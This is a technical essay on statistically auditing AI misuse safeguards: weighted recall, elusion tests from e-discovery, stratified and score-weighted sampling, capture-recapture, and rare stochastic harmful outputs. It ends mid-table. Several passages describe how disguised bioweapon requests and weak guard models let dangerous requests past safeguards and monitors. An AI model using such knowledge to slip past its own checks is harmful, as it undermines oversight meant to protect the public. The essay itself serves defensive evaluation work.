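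Developers sometimes keep these kinds of evidence apart. In the system card for its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, Anthropic discusses their responses to prompts about its usage policy separately from the red-teaming of their cybersecurity safeguards. It summarises the cybersecurity evidence by judging the safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. A single refusal rate for both would have been harder to interpret. Auditors who use an existing collection of requests should also examine its contents before relying on its label. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) did this for Anthropic's widely used Helpful and Harmless dataset, with both manual and automated checks.

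### How weighting changes recall

Recall as defined so far weights every dangerous request equally. Other weightings can give very different results from the same misses. The table below divides the running example's 1,000 dangerous requests into three kinds, with invented figures and severity weights.

| Kind of request | Dangerous | Stopped | Missed | Recall | Severity weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
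| Cyberattack | 800 | 760 | 40 | 95% | 1 |
| Chemical weapon | 150 | 120 | 30 | 80% | 10 |
| Biological weapon | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40% | 100 |

Suppose also that one user sent 500 of the cyberattack requests, perhaps with an automated script, and that the safeguard stopped them all. Another 100 users sent five dangerous requests each, and each of them got one through. The general formula is

weighted recall = total weight of the stopped dangerous requests ÷ total weight of all dangerous requests

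| Weighting | Weight of each request | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| By request | 1 | 90% |
| By user | 1 ÷ the number of dangerous requests from that user | 80% |
| By kind | 1 ÷ the number of dangerous requests of that kind | 72% |
| By severity | The severity weight of its kind | 54% |

When each request counts equally, one prolific user supplies half the data. Weighting by user counts that person as only one of 101, but the resulting 80% may still overstate safety, because 100 of the 101 users received a dangerous answer. If a single answer is enough to cause harm, the share of users who received no dangerous answer, here 1%, is more relevant.

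Weighting by severity comes closest to what people worry about, but no sample can determine the weights or λ in the cost formula, and a company could choose weights that make its safeguard look better. It seems best to publish recall separately for each kind of danger, with the counts. In this example, a reader would see that the safeguard misses 60% of requests about biological weapons, which a single figure of 90% would hide.

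Prompt sets also give some kinds of request more weight than others, even when nobody chose the weights deliberately. BioTIER's most dangerous tier contains 63% of the prompts that a model should refuse when they come from members of the public, so it dominates the combined score. If that tier had fewer prompts, each model's score would probably be different, even though the models would behave the same.

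Another kind of weight corrects for uneven sampling. Anthropic uses AI monitors to look for misbehaviour by the models its own staff use. ai.rud.is lists the rates at which one of them samples traffic: 25% of potentially impactful actions from common coding tools, 0.2% of other internal tool-using traffic, and 0.02% of the rest. Suppose this monitor found ten problems at the 25% rate and one at the 0.2% rate. Each problem found at 25% represents about four, and each found at 0.2% represents about 500, so the estimated totals are 40 and 500, even though the raw count is higher for coding tools. The estimate of 500 is very uncertain because it is based on a single finding. An auditor who samples a log of dangerous requests at uneven rates needs the same correction.

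Changes in what a log covers can also distort comparisons over time. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. After such a change, the number of problems found could rise because there are more problems or simply because more traffic is monitored.

### Why traffic samples miss a determined adversary

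The people who matter most for catastrophic risk may send very few of the requests in a log. Suppose one careful person sends 20 of the 1,000 dangerous requests in the running example. A random sample of 100,000 from the ten million requests has an 82% chance of containing none of those 20. Even if an auditor read the whole log, the 20 requests would have little effect on the headline figure. Recall is 90% if all 20 are among the 100 misses, and it would have been 92% if the safeguard had stopped all 20.

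A careful person also tries to make each request look legitimate, so a grader may overlook harmful requests that the system missed, which raises measured recall. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes cases in which users disguised the purpose of biological research. Over 30 days of activity, Anthropic identified about 35 distinct, potentially concerning research efforts. It could not establish whether the people behind them meant harm. Those in the published case studies were working scientists. A grader who sees one request from the middle of a project has little chance of judging intent, since Anthropic could not do so with its own records of the activity.

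ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic has caught several attacks on its customers, carried out through compromised accounts, only by looking across many requests over time. An audit meant to find such attackers might therefore sample accounts or whole projects instead of single requests, though attackers would still be rare in the sample.

Past traffic shows how the safeguard handled the requests people made at the time. A determined person adapts to refusals and may look for the requests the safeguard handles worst, so the average over everyone else's requests is a poor guide to that person's chances of success. Red-teaming imitates this behaviour, so it is a better test of how the safeguard handles such people, but it cannot show how common they are.

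### Privacy, deletion and hazardous material

An auditor may not have access to the right frame, because conversations with an AI system can contain medical details, business secrets and unpublished research, and users have not usually agreed to let an outside auditor read them. One compromise is for the auditor to work inside the company's systems and take away only labels and counts. This protects users, but the auditor then depends on the company to supply a complete log, and the human-feedback gap shows that a company may not know its log is incomplete. Outside access to usage data is still at an early stage. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot that year with a research group at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

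Deletion shrinks the sampling frame further. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who previously had an agreement that it would keep none. If a company deletes everything after 30 days, an auditor who arrives once a year can sample only about a twelfth of the year's traffic, and none of the traffic that the company never stored. The review of the human-feedback gap was possible only because Anthropic still had transcripts going back eleven months. An auditor could avoid much of the problem by drawing a small random sample every week and keeping only that, though the users in it would lose some privacy.

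The sample itself may be hazardous. A file of requests that got past a biological safeguard, together with the answers, would be useful to the people the safeguard is meant to stop. Few readers should see it, and they need the expertise to judge it and secure systems to store it. The auditor can't publish it, so outsiders can't check the grading. Descriptions of weak points call for similar caution. Anthropic left specific weaknesses of its internal monitoring out of the public version of its August report, partly to keep them out of future models' training data.

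An auditor can still describe the sampling frame publicly without exposing users or hazardous details. The description should give the dates, products and routes that the log covers, the number of requests from each, and the share of traffic that the company excluded or had already deleted.

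## Estimating recall from a random sample

Suppose an auditor has the full log of the ten million requests in the running example, a settled criterion, and a reader who never makes a mistake. The stopped pool is the easy place to start because it holds only 50,000 requests, and the company has probably looked at many of them already. Reading them all would give the auditor the number of dangerous requests caught, 900, and the precision, 1.8%. It would not give the recall, which also depends on the misses, all of which are in the passed pool.

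### Why the auditor has to read passed requests

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that labeling more requests from the stopped pool can't make up for this. For example, two services could have the same log and the same stopped pool, but all 9,950,000 passed requests could be harmless at the first, making recall 100%, and dangerous at the second, making recall 0.009%. An auditor who labels only stopped requests sees the same labels at both services, so any method of calculating an upper limit on the misses must give the same answer for both. To be right about the second service, that limit has to be 9,950,000, which is the total number of passed requests and so doesn't rule out any possible number of misses.

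Excluding absurd cases like the second service barely narrows the range of possible recall. Even if an auditor reasonably assumes that dangerous requests are no more common among passed requests than among stopped ones, elusion could be as high as 1.8%, which would mean 179,100 misses and a recall of 0.5%. A company that reports only on the requests its safeguard stopped has therefore given almost no evidence about recall, however carefully it labelled them.

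The same paper shows roughly how many passed requests the auditor has to read. Suppose the auditor wants to rule out m or more misses among N passed requests and sets two conditions. If there are m or more misses, the audit should wrongly rule them out at most 5% of the time. If there are no misses, the audit should rule out m or more at least 95% of the time.

Now run the audit on a pool with no misses, and let T be the number of passed requests that the auditor reads. Then hide m dangerous requests at random places in the pool and run the audit again. The chance that the auditor comes across any of them is at most m × T ÷ N. An auditor who comes across none sees the same labels as before and reaches the same conclusion, which is now wrong. The chance of a wrong conclusion is therefore at least 95% − m × T ÷ N. Since the first condition limits that chance to 5%,

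T ≥ 0.9 × N ÷ m

In general, the 0.9 is 1 − β − δ, where δ is the permitted chance of false assurance and β is the permitted chance of failing to clear a clean pool. If the number of requests read varies between runs, T is the average number.

The proof also covers adaptive audits, in which the auditor chooses each request based on the labels so far. Adapting doesn't help in a clean pool because every label is "harmless", so the labels don't help the auditor decide where to look next. Labelling the entire stopped pool doesn't help either. To rule out 100 or more misses in the running example, the auditor must read at least 89,550 passed requests on average. A plain random sample of about 294,000 with no misses is enough. Other designs can therefore save at most about two-thirds of the reading in a clean pool, unless the auditor assumes something about where misses are likely to be.

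### The rule of three and exact bounds

If the elusion is p, a random sample of n passed requests contains no misses with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on elusion after a clean sample is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded. A clean sample of 299 requests gives an upper bound of 1%, and halving the bound takes about twice as many requests.

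When the sample contains misses, the upper bound is the value of p at which the probability of getting that many misses or fewer is 5%. This is about 4.7 ÷ n for one miss, 6.3 ÷ n for two and 7.8 ÷ n for three. These are exact binomial bounds, also known as Clopper–Pearson bounds. "Exact" means that they hold at least 95% of the time at any sample size, though they can be higher than necessary.

The more familiar formula, an estimate plus or minus a margin of error, does not have this guarantee. Oard and Webber warn that it is quite inaccurate unless the sample is large and the share is not too far from one half, and elusion in the running example is about one in 100,000. The margin is also zero when the sample contains no misses, so a sample of one harmless request would give an estimated recall of 100% with no margin of error.

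Binomial bounds assume that the auditor can draw the same request twice. An auditor who never repeats a request can use the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for the pool's size. The two methods give nearly the same answer unless the sample is a large part of the pool. To certify a recall of 99% in the running example, the auditor would need about 3.3 million clean draws by the rule of three and about 2.6 million by the hypergeometric calculation.

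### How little a clean sample proves

Suppose that the auditor has read the whole stopped pool, knows that the safeguard caught 900 dangerous requests, and then reads 3,000 passed requests without finding a miss. By the rule of three, elusion could still be as high as 0.1%. That is a tiny rate, but 0.1% of 9,950,000 is 9,950 misses. The lower bound on recall is

900 ÷ (900 + 9,950) ≈ 8%

The auditor can't use a clean sample of 3,000 to confidently tell a safeguard with 90% recall from one with 9% recall. A safeguard with 9% recall, which caught 900 dangerous requests and let through 9,000, would still produce a clean sample about one time in 15.

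The next table gives the number of clean draws needed for higher recall. The last column shows how often a sample of that size would be clean in the running example, which has 100 misses.

| Recall to certify | Most misses allowed | Clean draws needed | Chance that the sample is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | about 9,950 | 3,000 | 97% |
| 50% | 900 | 33,000 | 72% |
| 75% | 300 | 99,000 | 37% |
| 90% | 100 | 291,000 | 5% |
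| 95% | 47 | 602,000 | 0.2% |
| 99% | 9 | 2.6 million | almost zero |

If an audit is sized to allow no misses, a fairly good safeguard will often fail it. With 99,000 draws, a safeguard with a true recall of 90% would fail to be certified at 75% recall nearly two times in three. It is better to plan a larger sample and allow for a few misses. With about 440,000 draws, the auditor could find up to seven misses and still certify 75% recall, and the same safeguard would pass about nine times in ten.

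These are a lot of requests for people to read. Oard and Webber quote an industry average of 50 to 60 documents an hour for legal review. At 60 an hour, 291,000 requests would take 4,850 hours, more than two years' work for one person. Chatbot requests are often shorter than legal documents, so they may take less time to read. An AI grader could also do the first reading and leave the experts only the requests it flags.

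### Sampling both pools

So far the auditor has read all 50,000 stopped requests. If that is too many, the auditor can draw one random sample from the stopped pool and another from the passed pool. The first gives a lower bound on the number of dangerous requests caught, and the second gives an upper bound on the number missed. Then

recall ≥ lowest number caught ÷ (lowest number caught + highest number missed)

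Either bound can be wrong, so the auditor divides the 5% error allowance between them. If each has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is no more than 5%, and the result holds with 95% confidence.

Suppose the auditor reads 5,000 stopped requests and finds 90 dangerous ones, and reads 300,000 passed requests and finds three. These numbers are roughly what we would expect in the running example. The auditor then estimates recall as follows.

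| | Stopped pool | Passed pool |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in the pool | 50,000 | 9,950,000 |
| Requests read | 5,000 | 300,000 |
| Dangerous requests found | 90 | 3 |
| Best estimate for the whole pool | 900 | about 100 |
| Exact bound on the dangerous share, at 2.5% error | at least 1.45% | at most 0.0029% |
| Bound for the whole pool | at least 725 | at most 291 |

The best estimate of recall is 900 ÷ 1,000, or 90%. The lower bound is 725 ÷ (725 + 291), or about 71%. An auditor who publishes only the 90% figure omits most of the sample's information about how uncertain that estimate is.

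The allowance doesn't have to be split equally. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest giving more of it to the passed pool when that pool is the main source of uncertainty. With 4% for the passed pool and 1% for the stopped pool, the bound rises only to 72%. The auditor has to choose the split before seeing any labels, or they will be tempted to pick whichever split gives the better figure.

Reading more requests raises the bound more than dividing the same amount of reading differently. If the auditor read the other 45,000 stopped requests and found 900 dangerous ones in all, the bound would rise to about 78%. Reading another 300,000 passed requests and finding three more misses would raise it to about 77%. In this example, reading the rest of the stopped pool gives a slightly higher bound for much less reading, even though that pool contains no misses.

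A simpler design is to sample the whole log, ignoring the pools, and check how many of the dangerous requests in the sample the safeguard stopped. *Introducing “ei-Recall”*, a post on the legal search blog e-Discovery Team, rejects this method as unworkable and very costly when relevant documents are rare. It does require a lot of reading, but the two-pool design doesn't always require less. A sample of 305,000 requests from the whole log, as many as the auditor read above, would be expected to contain about 30 dangerous requests, of which 27 were stopped. The lower bound on recall would then be about 76%, higher than the 71% from two pools. The passed pool makes up 99.5% of the log, so sampling it separately saves almost no reading, and the two-pool bound assumes bad luck in both samples at once. The two-pool design makes more sense when the company has already labelled the stopped pool,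 or can have it labelled in full.

Sampling is much easier when relevant items are common. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari work through a case with 100,000 sentences, of which a filter selects 30,000. The auditor reads 500 of the selected sentences and finds 100 relevant, then reads 300 of the rest and finds none. From these 800 labels, the auditor can estimate that the filter caught at least 4,983 relevant sentences and missed at most 853, so recall is at least 85%. Finding one relevant sentence among the 300 would have lowered that bound to 79%, and finding two would have lowered it to 75%.

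Lawyers wanted such bounds for years. Oard and Webber described nine approximate ways, several of them unreliable, to calculate a recall interval from two samples. They reported in 2013 that nobody had yet derived an exact interval. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's bound is one-sided and conservative, but it comes with a guarantee.

The guarantee assumes perfect labels. If the reader overlooks some misses, the auditor can divide the upper bound on elusion by the smallest share of misses that the reader is sure to recognise. For a reader who recognises at least half, the 291 misses become 582 and the lower bound on recall falls from 71% to about 55%. Harmless items wrongly marked dangerous make the result more cautious if they are in the passed pool, but in the stopped pool they inflate the number caught and can make recall look too high. Experts should therefore confirm the dangerous labels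 in the stopped pool.

### The elusion test in lawsuits

U.S. courts have experience with a simpler audit of this kind, called an elusion test. A party that has searched its files reads a random sample of the documents it did not hand over (the null set). In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al*, a 2018 case in federal court in Illinois, the plaintiffs asked for this test after a keyword search, and Mallinckrodt objected to the expense. According to the National Law Review, the judge found the objection far too weak and held that sampling the null set is as useful after a keyword search as after a machine learning search. *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* (e-Discovery Team, 2018) explains that the court required the test as part of the duty to make reasonable efforts.

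The result depends on what the null set includes. eDiscovery Today's *Elusion Testing* (2023) describes a patent dispute in which an agreed order required the company Deal Genius to redo part of its email search and then test what it had left out. The law firm Sidley notes that the null set in that case included both the documents that matched no search term and those that matched a term but that reviewers judged irrelevant. A party that tests only the first group will miss any relevant documents that its reviewers rejected.

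An auditor also can't judge recall from an elusion rate without comparing the estimated misses with the number of relevant documents found. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, an article by e-discovery specialist Lilith Bat-Leah for the professional association ACEDS, shows this with two cases (TAR, technology-assisted review, is document search with machine learning). In both, software leaves 100,000 documents unread, and lawyers find five relevant ones in a sample of 383, so the elusion rate is the same. The unread pile therefore holds between about 400 and 3,000 relevant documents. If the search had already found 30,000 relevant documents, recall is between 91% and 99%. If it had found 4,000, recall is between 57% and 91%.

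### Why the customary samples are too small

The 383 comes from a common software setting, a 95% confidence level with a margin of error of 5 percentage points. A stricter convention uses a margin of 2 points and needs at most 2,399 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) remarks on the field's "odd fixation" with that number. Oard and Webber point out that the convention determines only how precisely the lawyers measure the rate, not what rate is acceptable. They also found that the proposed protocol in one prominent case called for a confidence interval on elusion but not on recall. In another, the protocol set a minimum recall of 75% but apparently required only a single best estimate.

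A margin of 2 points is reasonable when the rate is around 50% but useless when it is 0.001%. In the running example, 900 dangerous requests are known to be caught. If a sample of 383 passed requests contains no dangerous ones, the lower bound on recall is about 1%. With a clean sample of 2,399, it is about 7%. e-Discovery Team advises sampling at least 1,500 documents for a legal search of any significant size, and a clean sample of that size would give a lower bound of about 4% here.

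Bat-Leah's remedy is to work backwards from the recall target. With 4,000 relevant documents found and a target of 75%, the search can have missed at most 1,333, which is 1.33% of the unread pile. She expects an elusion of about 0.65% and calculates that a sample of 1,078 documents is enough to show that the true rate is below 1.33%. If the lawyers find three relevant documents in that sample, recall is between 83% and 99%. The same reasoning produced the much larger numbers for the running example, where the safeguard caught fewer items and let through about a hundred times as many.

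Some vendors have encouraged people to trust small samples too much. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses "purveyors and pundits" of grossly exaggerating how accurately sampling can estimate recall.

### Errors that an elusion test cannot detect

A large sample from the null set can still give the wrong recall if the other numbers in the calculation are wrong. Douglas Forrest, who advises plaintiffs on document searches, gives a hypothetical example in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. In a search of five million documents, reviewers mark 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and never see the other four million. A sample of the unseen documents suggests that 80,000 are relevant, so recall appears to be 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. But samples of the reviewed documents show that only 225,000 of those marked relevant were relevant, and that 300,000 of those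 marked irrelevant were actually relevant. The corrected recall is 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%.

Forrest's figures are hypothetical, and he works for the side that gains from stricter tests, but real searches have shown gaps nearly as large. He cites a 2024 study in which an elusion-only method put recall at 94% and a fuller sample put it at 65%. He also quotes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which an elusion test put recall at 100% and an expert's blind review of a random sample from all the documents put it at 64%. Human reviewers had wrongly rejected relevant documents, which the elusion test did not sample. Courts in two large cases, over assaults on Uber passengers and over insulin prices, have since refused to accept an elusion sample alone.

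Both errors could occur in an audit of an AI safeguard. If a company counted all 50,000 stopped requests as dangerous, it would calculate a recall of 50,000 ÷ 50,100, or 99.8%, even if it had the correct number of misses. After 3,000 clean draws, the same mistake would raise the lower bound on recall from 8% to 83%. The second error would occur if a classifier flagged a request, a reviewer cleared it by mistake, and the auditor sampled only requests that nobody had flagged. To prevent this, the passed pool has to include every request that received an answer.

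### What a small elusion test is good for

Bat-Leah notes that the elusion test is easier to plan and interpret than the alternatives and may spare lawyers from reading many irrelevant documents. It can also expose a bad search. Oard and Webber recount an experiment by Blair and Maron in which lawyers in a real case kept searching until they were confident they had found 75% of the relevant documents. The lawyers then read a sample of the documents their searches had not retrieved, and the estimated recall was only about 20%.

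A small sample can more easily show that a safeguard performs badly than that it performs well. Suppose the auditor in the running example read just 383 passed requests, which would take about a day, and found one genuine miss. The auditor could then conclude with 95% confidence that there were at least about 1,300 misses in total and that recall was at most 40%.

A small sample will usually contain no dangerous requests, even when the safeguard has failed completely. If someone switched it off in the running example, all 1,000 dangerous requests would get through, but a sample of 3,000 would still have a 74% chance of containing none of them. The auditor would need about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one. For a kind of request that makes up 1% of traffic, such as a common breach of policy, 300 draws would give the same chance.

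## Sampling methods for very rare dangerous requests

In a simple random sample of the passed pool, nearly every request labeled is plainly harmless. An auditor may do better by having a classifier give every passed request a risk score, then reading a larger share of the high-scored ones. The auditor uses the score only to choose which requests to read. People, or graders they have checked, still decide which requests are dangerous, and the auditor corrects for the uneven sampling afterwards.

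### Stratified samples

One way to use the scores is to divide the pool into groups, called strata, and draw a random sample from each. If N is the size of the pool, N_h the size of stratum h, and p_h the share of dangerous requests in the sample from that stratum, then

estimated elusion = sum over all strata of (N_h ÷ N) × p_h

Suppose the top-scored 1% of passed requests in the running example contains 80 of the 100 misses, and the auditor reads 10,000 requests from each of two strata.

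| | Top-scored 1% | Other 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 99,500 | 9,850,500 |
| Misses | 80 | 20 |
| Requests read | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Misses the auditor will probably find | about 8 | 0 |
| Estimated misses in the stratum | about 80 | 0 |

The estimated number of misses is 80, which gives an estimated recall of 900 ÷ 980, or 92%. This is close to the truth and required only 20,000 labels. A simple random sample of the same size would contain no misses about 82% of the time.

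The estimator is also unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repeated audits, but the estimate from any one audit can be far off. About one audit in 50 would find a miss in the lower stratum. That miss would count as 985 misses, and the estimated recall would drop to about 46%.

The estimate varies least if each stratum gets labels in proportion to N_h × σ_h, where N_h is the number of requests in the stratum and σ_h is the standard deviation of their labels. When misses are rare, σ_h is roughly the square root of the share of the stratum's requests that are dangerous. Here the rule gives about a sixth of the labels to the top 1% and the rest to the lower stratum, which is so large that even a few misses there matter. With 300,000 labels divided this way, the standard error would be about 29 misses, compared with 57 for a simple random sample.

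### Inverse-probability weights

The auditor can also give every request its own chance of selection, with no strata. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator then weights each miss in the sample by the inverse of that chance:

estimated misses = sum over the misses in the sample of 1 ÷ (chance of selecting that request)

This is the same correction as for Anthropic's uneven monitoring rates and, like the stratified estimator, it is unbiased.

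Suppose an auditor selects 50% of high-scored requests, 10% of middling ones and 1% of low-scored ones, each at random. The auditor finds 30 misses in the high-scored group, 3 in the middling group and none in the low-scored group. Dividing each count by the chance of selection gives an estimate of 30 ÷ 0.5 + 3 ÷ 0.1 + 0 ÷ 0.01 = 90 misses. One low-scored miss would have added 100, more than doubling the estimate. If some requests had no chance of selection, the estimate would leave out any misses among them, and no weighting could correct for this.

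### Label savings on news comments and Reddit

Wei and colleagues measured how many labels stratification saves. They reused the news-site comments and the ten-keyword filter with 33% recall, and simulated an auditor who could see a comment's label only by requesting it. Of the comments the filter did not flag, 4.1% were toxic. The simulated auditor had to estimate that share to within a fifth of its value with 95% confidence, which would place the filter's recall between about 29% and 38%.

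The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on 100,000 other comments to produce the scores. They sorted the passed comments by score into eight bins of equal size and labelled 50 pilot comments in each. They used these labels to estimate σ_h roughly for each bin, then allocated the remaining labels based on those estimates.

| Method | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 2,247 |
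| Eight bins, scores from a simple word-based model | about 1,240 |
| Eight bins, scores from RoBERTa | about 940 |
| RoBERTa scores with ideal bins and allocation | 353 |

The RoBERTa design needs 58% fewer labels. No auditor could achieve the result in the last row, because finding the ideal bins and allocation requires knowing the labels in advance, but that result shows that better binning could save a good deal more.

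The researchers recommend making bins with equal numbers of items instead of equal score ranges, using pilot labels to decide how many items to sample from each bin, and considering the size of the pilot. If violations are common, a large pilot can use more labels than the whole estimate needs. If they are rare, a larger pilot helps because a small one provides too little information about each bin. A poor classifier reduces the saving but does not bias the estimate, since people label the sample and it includes items from every bin.

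Wei and colleagues then used the method to estimate what share of personal attacks moderators had removed from six Reddit forums in December 2022. They had trained their classifier on a seventh forum, and they labelled 400 visible comments from each of the six. Stratification reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%, less than in the simulation, perhaps because the classifier was trained on a different forum. One annotator could label about 600 comments an hour, so the forum that needed the most labels, about 5,000, would take little more than a working day.

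The estimated recall ranged from 10% on r/politics to 84% on r/legaladvice. These are upper bounds, because the researchers had incomplete records of removed comments and counted every removal as a personal attack. The moderators of r/legaladvice removed 7.65% of all comments, many of them for being off topic, so true recall there could be far below 84%. Stratifying the visible comments doesn't correct this error, which is in the count of removed attacks.

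Personal attacks made up between 1.5% and 7% of visible comments on these forums. In the running example, dangerous requests are more than a thousand times rarer than that among passed requests. With simple random sampling, estimating a share to within a fifth of its true value takes 9,508 labels when the share is 1% and 95,941 when it is 0.1%. At an elusion of 0.001%, the same formula gives about 9.6 million labels, or about 4.9 million after a correction for pool size.

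The pilot would fail too, because with eight equal bins and 50 pilot labels in each, there is a 99.6% chance that all 400 items labeled in the running example would be harmless, wherever the misses were. Wei and colleagues add one imaginary violation and one imaginary harmless item to each bin so that none ends up with no labels. If the pilot found no violations, every bin would therefore have the same estimated violation rate and get the same number of labels, which is hardly better than a simple random sample. For very rare dangers, the auditor has to base the allocation on prior knowledge or a much larger pilot.

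### Score-weighted sampling at Pinterest

Pinterest has used individual selection chances in daily production for over a year. The system that Dobi and colleagues describe estimates what share of each day's views went to content that broke a given policy. Each item gets a weight:

weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

The score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and score affect selection, and both are 1 in production. The small constant ε gives even the lowest-scored items some chance of selection. The system draws a sample in proportion to these weights, an AI model labels it, and the estimator divides each item's contribution by its selection probability. (When an item can be drawn twice, statisticians call this the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator. Pinterest can use a Horvitz–Thompson version when it cannot.)

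In three policy areas, adding the score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 over sampling by views alone, with the same number of labels. Pinterest keeps the absolute rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell how rare the violations were or whether the gain would hold at the prevalence in the running example.

Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations, and drew samples of 10,000. Raising γ from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval 46% narrower, and raising it to 2 narrowed it by about another 15%. At 4, a fifth of the sample were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1 because a few low-scored items had such large weights that they dominated the result. The 10,000 labels then gave only about as much precision as 100 equally weighted ones.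 The researchers advise using the smallest γ that finds enough violations.

They also made the simulated scores less accurate, as might happen when a classifier goes out of date. This widened the interval by up to 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value.

Wrong labels are harder to deal with because weighted sampling doesn't reduce their effect. The weights that correct for uneven selection also restore false violations to their full share of the estimate. At a prevalence of 0.1%, an AI labeller that wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless content as violating still produces about as many false violations as real ones. Low-scored items carry large weights because they are rarely sampled, so one wrongly marked item can count as thousands of violations.

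When the measured rate rises suddenly, Pinterest therefore labels the same items again and sends the violations that most influence the estimate to experts before accepting that the rise is real. An auditor of an AI safeguard could do the same, with experts first checking the dangerous labels that carry the largest weights.

### How far the auditor can trust the scores

Suppose the auditor in the running example reads the entire top-scored 1% and so knows that it holds exactly 80 misses. A clean sample of 10,000 from the other 99% still allows, by the rule of three, about 2,955 misses there. The lower bound on recall is

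900 ÷ (900 + 80 + 2,955) ≈ 23%

The best estimate from the same labels is 92%. Using scores improves the precision of the estimate much more than it raises the lower bound. Reading all of the top 1% and 200,500 of the remaining requests would take 300,000 labels. If the second sample contained no misses, which would happen about two times in three, the lower bound would be 80%. A simple random sample of 300,000 with the expected three misses gives a lower bound of 78%.

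The minimum number of labels that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved necessary also applies to the low-scored requests on their own. To rule out 100 or more misses among them, the auditor needs at least about 89,000 labels, almost as many as for the whole passed pool. If the auditor instead assumes that the top 1% holds at least 80% of all misses, finding 80 misses there means at most 20 are elsewhere, so recall is at least 90%. The auditor cannot test that assumption by reading requests only from the top 1%.

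Guard models sometimes give dangerous requests low scores. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested six of them on 33 threatening biology tasks and 40 routine ones. Mistral's Shieldstral gave the threatening tasks a mean score of 0.005 and the routine ones 0.072. It scored a randomly chosen threatening task above a randomly chosen routine one only 41% of the time. Llama Guard 4 caught the most threats, 76%, but also flagged 55% of the routine tasks.

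LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, ran this test on tasks from its own benchmark, so an independent repeat would be useful. The sample is also small. With 33 and 40 tasks, the 95% interval around 41% runs from roughly 28% to 54%, so Shieldstral may be no worse than chance. Many of the threats were deliberately hard to recognise, and the tasks included long data files that most of these models weren't built to read. But disguised threats are the ones that matter to an auditor, because a safeguard has probably already stopped the obvious ones.

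*BioSecBench-Refusal*, the larger benchmark behind the test, contains 107 tasks by 14 experts. Its results for complete AI systems were similar, with nearly every system tested refusing the routine tasks more often than the threatening ones.

If an auditor used scores like Shieldstral's to stratify the running example, the top 1% might contain no misses. The estimator would still be unbiased, but most audits would find no misses in either stratum and report a recall of 100%. The risk is greatest if the scores come from the safeguard under audit. The safeguard missed those requests because it scored them too low, and its worst errors may be far below the threshold. Scores from an unrelated model work better. Even then, the auditor should keep a substantial random sample of low-scored requests, and a miss in that sample suggests that the scores have failed.

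### Capture-recapture

A second detector alone can also provide an estimate of recall. Biologists use the same idea to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably included about half the fish.

For a safeguard, the first catch is the set of dangerous requests it stopped. Suppose that a second detector searches the whole log of the running example and finds 200 requests that experts confirm are dangerous, and that the safeguard had already stopped 190 of them. Then

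estimated recall = 190 ÷ 200 = 95%

estimated number of dangerous requests = 900 × 200 ÷ 190 ≈ 947

The true recall is 90% and the true number of dangerous requests is 1,000. The method assumes that the second detector is equally likely to find a dangerous request whether or not the safeguard stopped it. In this example it found 190 of the 900 stopped requests, or 21%, but only 10 of the 100 missed requests, because both detectors recognise plainly worded requests and overlook disguised ones. If the second detector had found 20% of each group, it would have found 180 and 20, and the estimate would have been correct.

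A confidence interval won't reveal the problem. With 190 of 200 requests caught, the 95% lower bound is about 92%, which is above the true recall. Finding more requests with the same detector would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer. To estimate recall directly from relevant items, an auditor needs a fair sample of all of them, not just items found because a filter selected them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari make the same requirement in their own setting.

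If the second detector were nearly a copy of the safeguard, it would find no misses and the estimated recall would be 100%. Two guard models trained on similar data could come close to this. A detector that uses different information, such as an account's history or reports from outside investigators, is more likely to be independent, though the auditor can't confirm that from the overlap alone. A detector designed to look for the safeguard's known weaknesses would instead make recall look too low.

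The ten confirmed misses prove that recall is at most 900 ÷ 910, or 99%, however similar the two detectors are. Experts can also study these misses to see what the safeguard overlooks. The 95% figure is best treated as an optimistic guess when the detectors resemble each other.

### Requests the model refuses almost every time

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse the same prompt 999 times and answer it once. Recall calculated from a log is still correct for that log, because the log records what happened each time. But a test that sends such a prompt once will almost certainly record a refusal, and sending it ten times, as in the BioTIER study, has about a 1% chance of producing an answer.

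If the chance of an answer is q on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one answer in k tries is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If all 900 stopped requests in the running example had a q of 1 in 1,000, resending each of them once would produce about one extra miss and barely change recall. But a person who sent one of those requests a thousand times would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

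In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how common such prompts are. They sent 313 plainly worded harmful prompts to five small models. For each prompt, they took the model's most likely answer and then 10,000 random ones. The table shows the share of prompts that received at least one harmful answer.

| Model | Single answer | 10,000 answers |
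|---|---|---|
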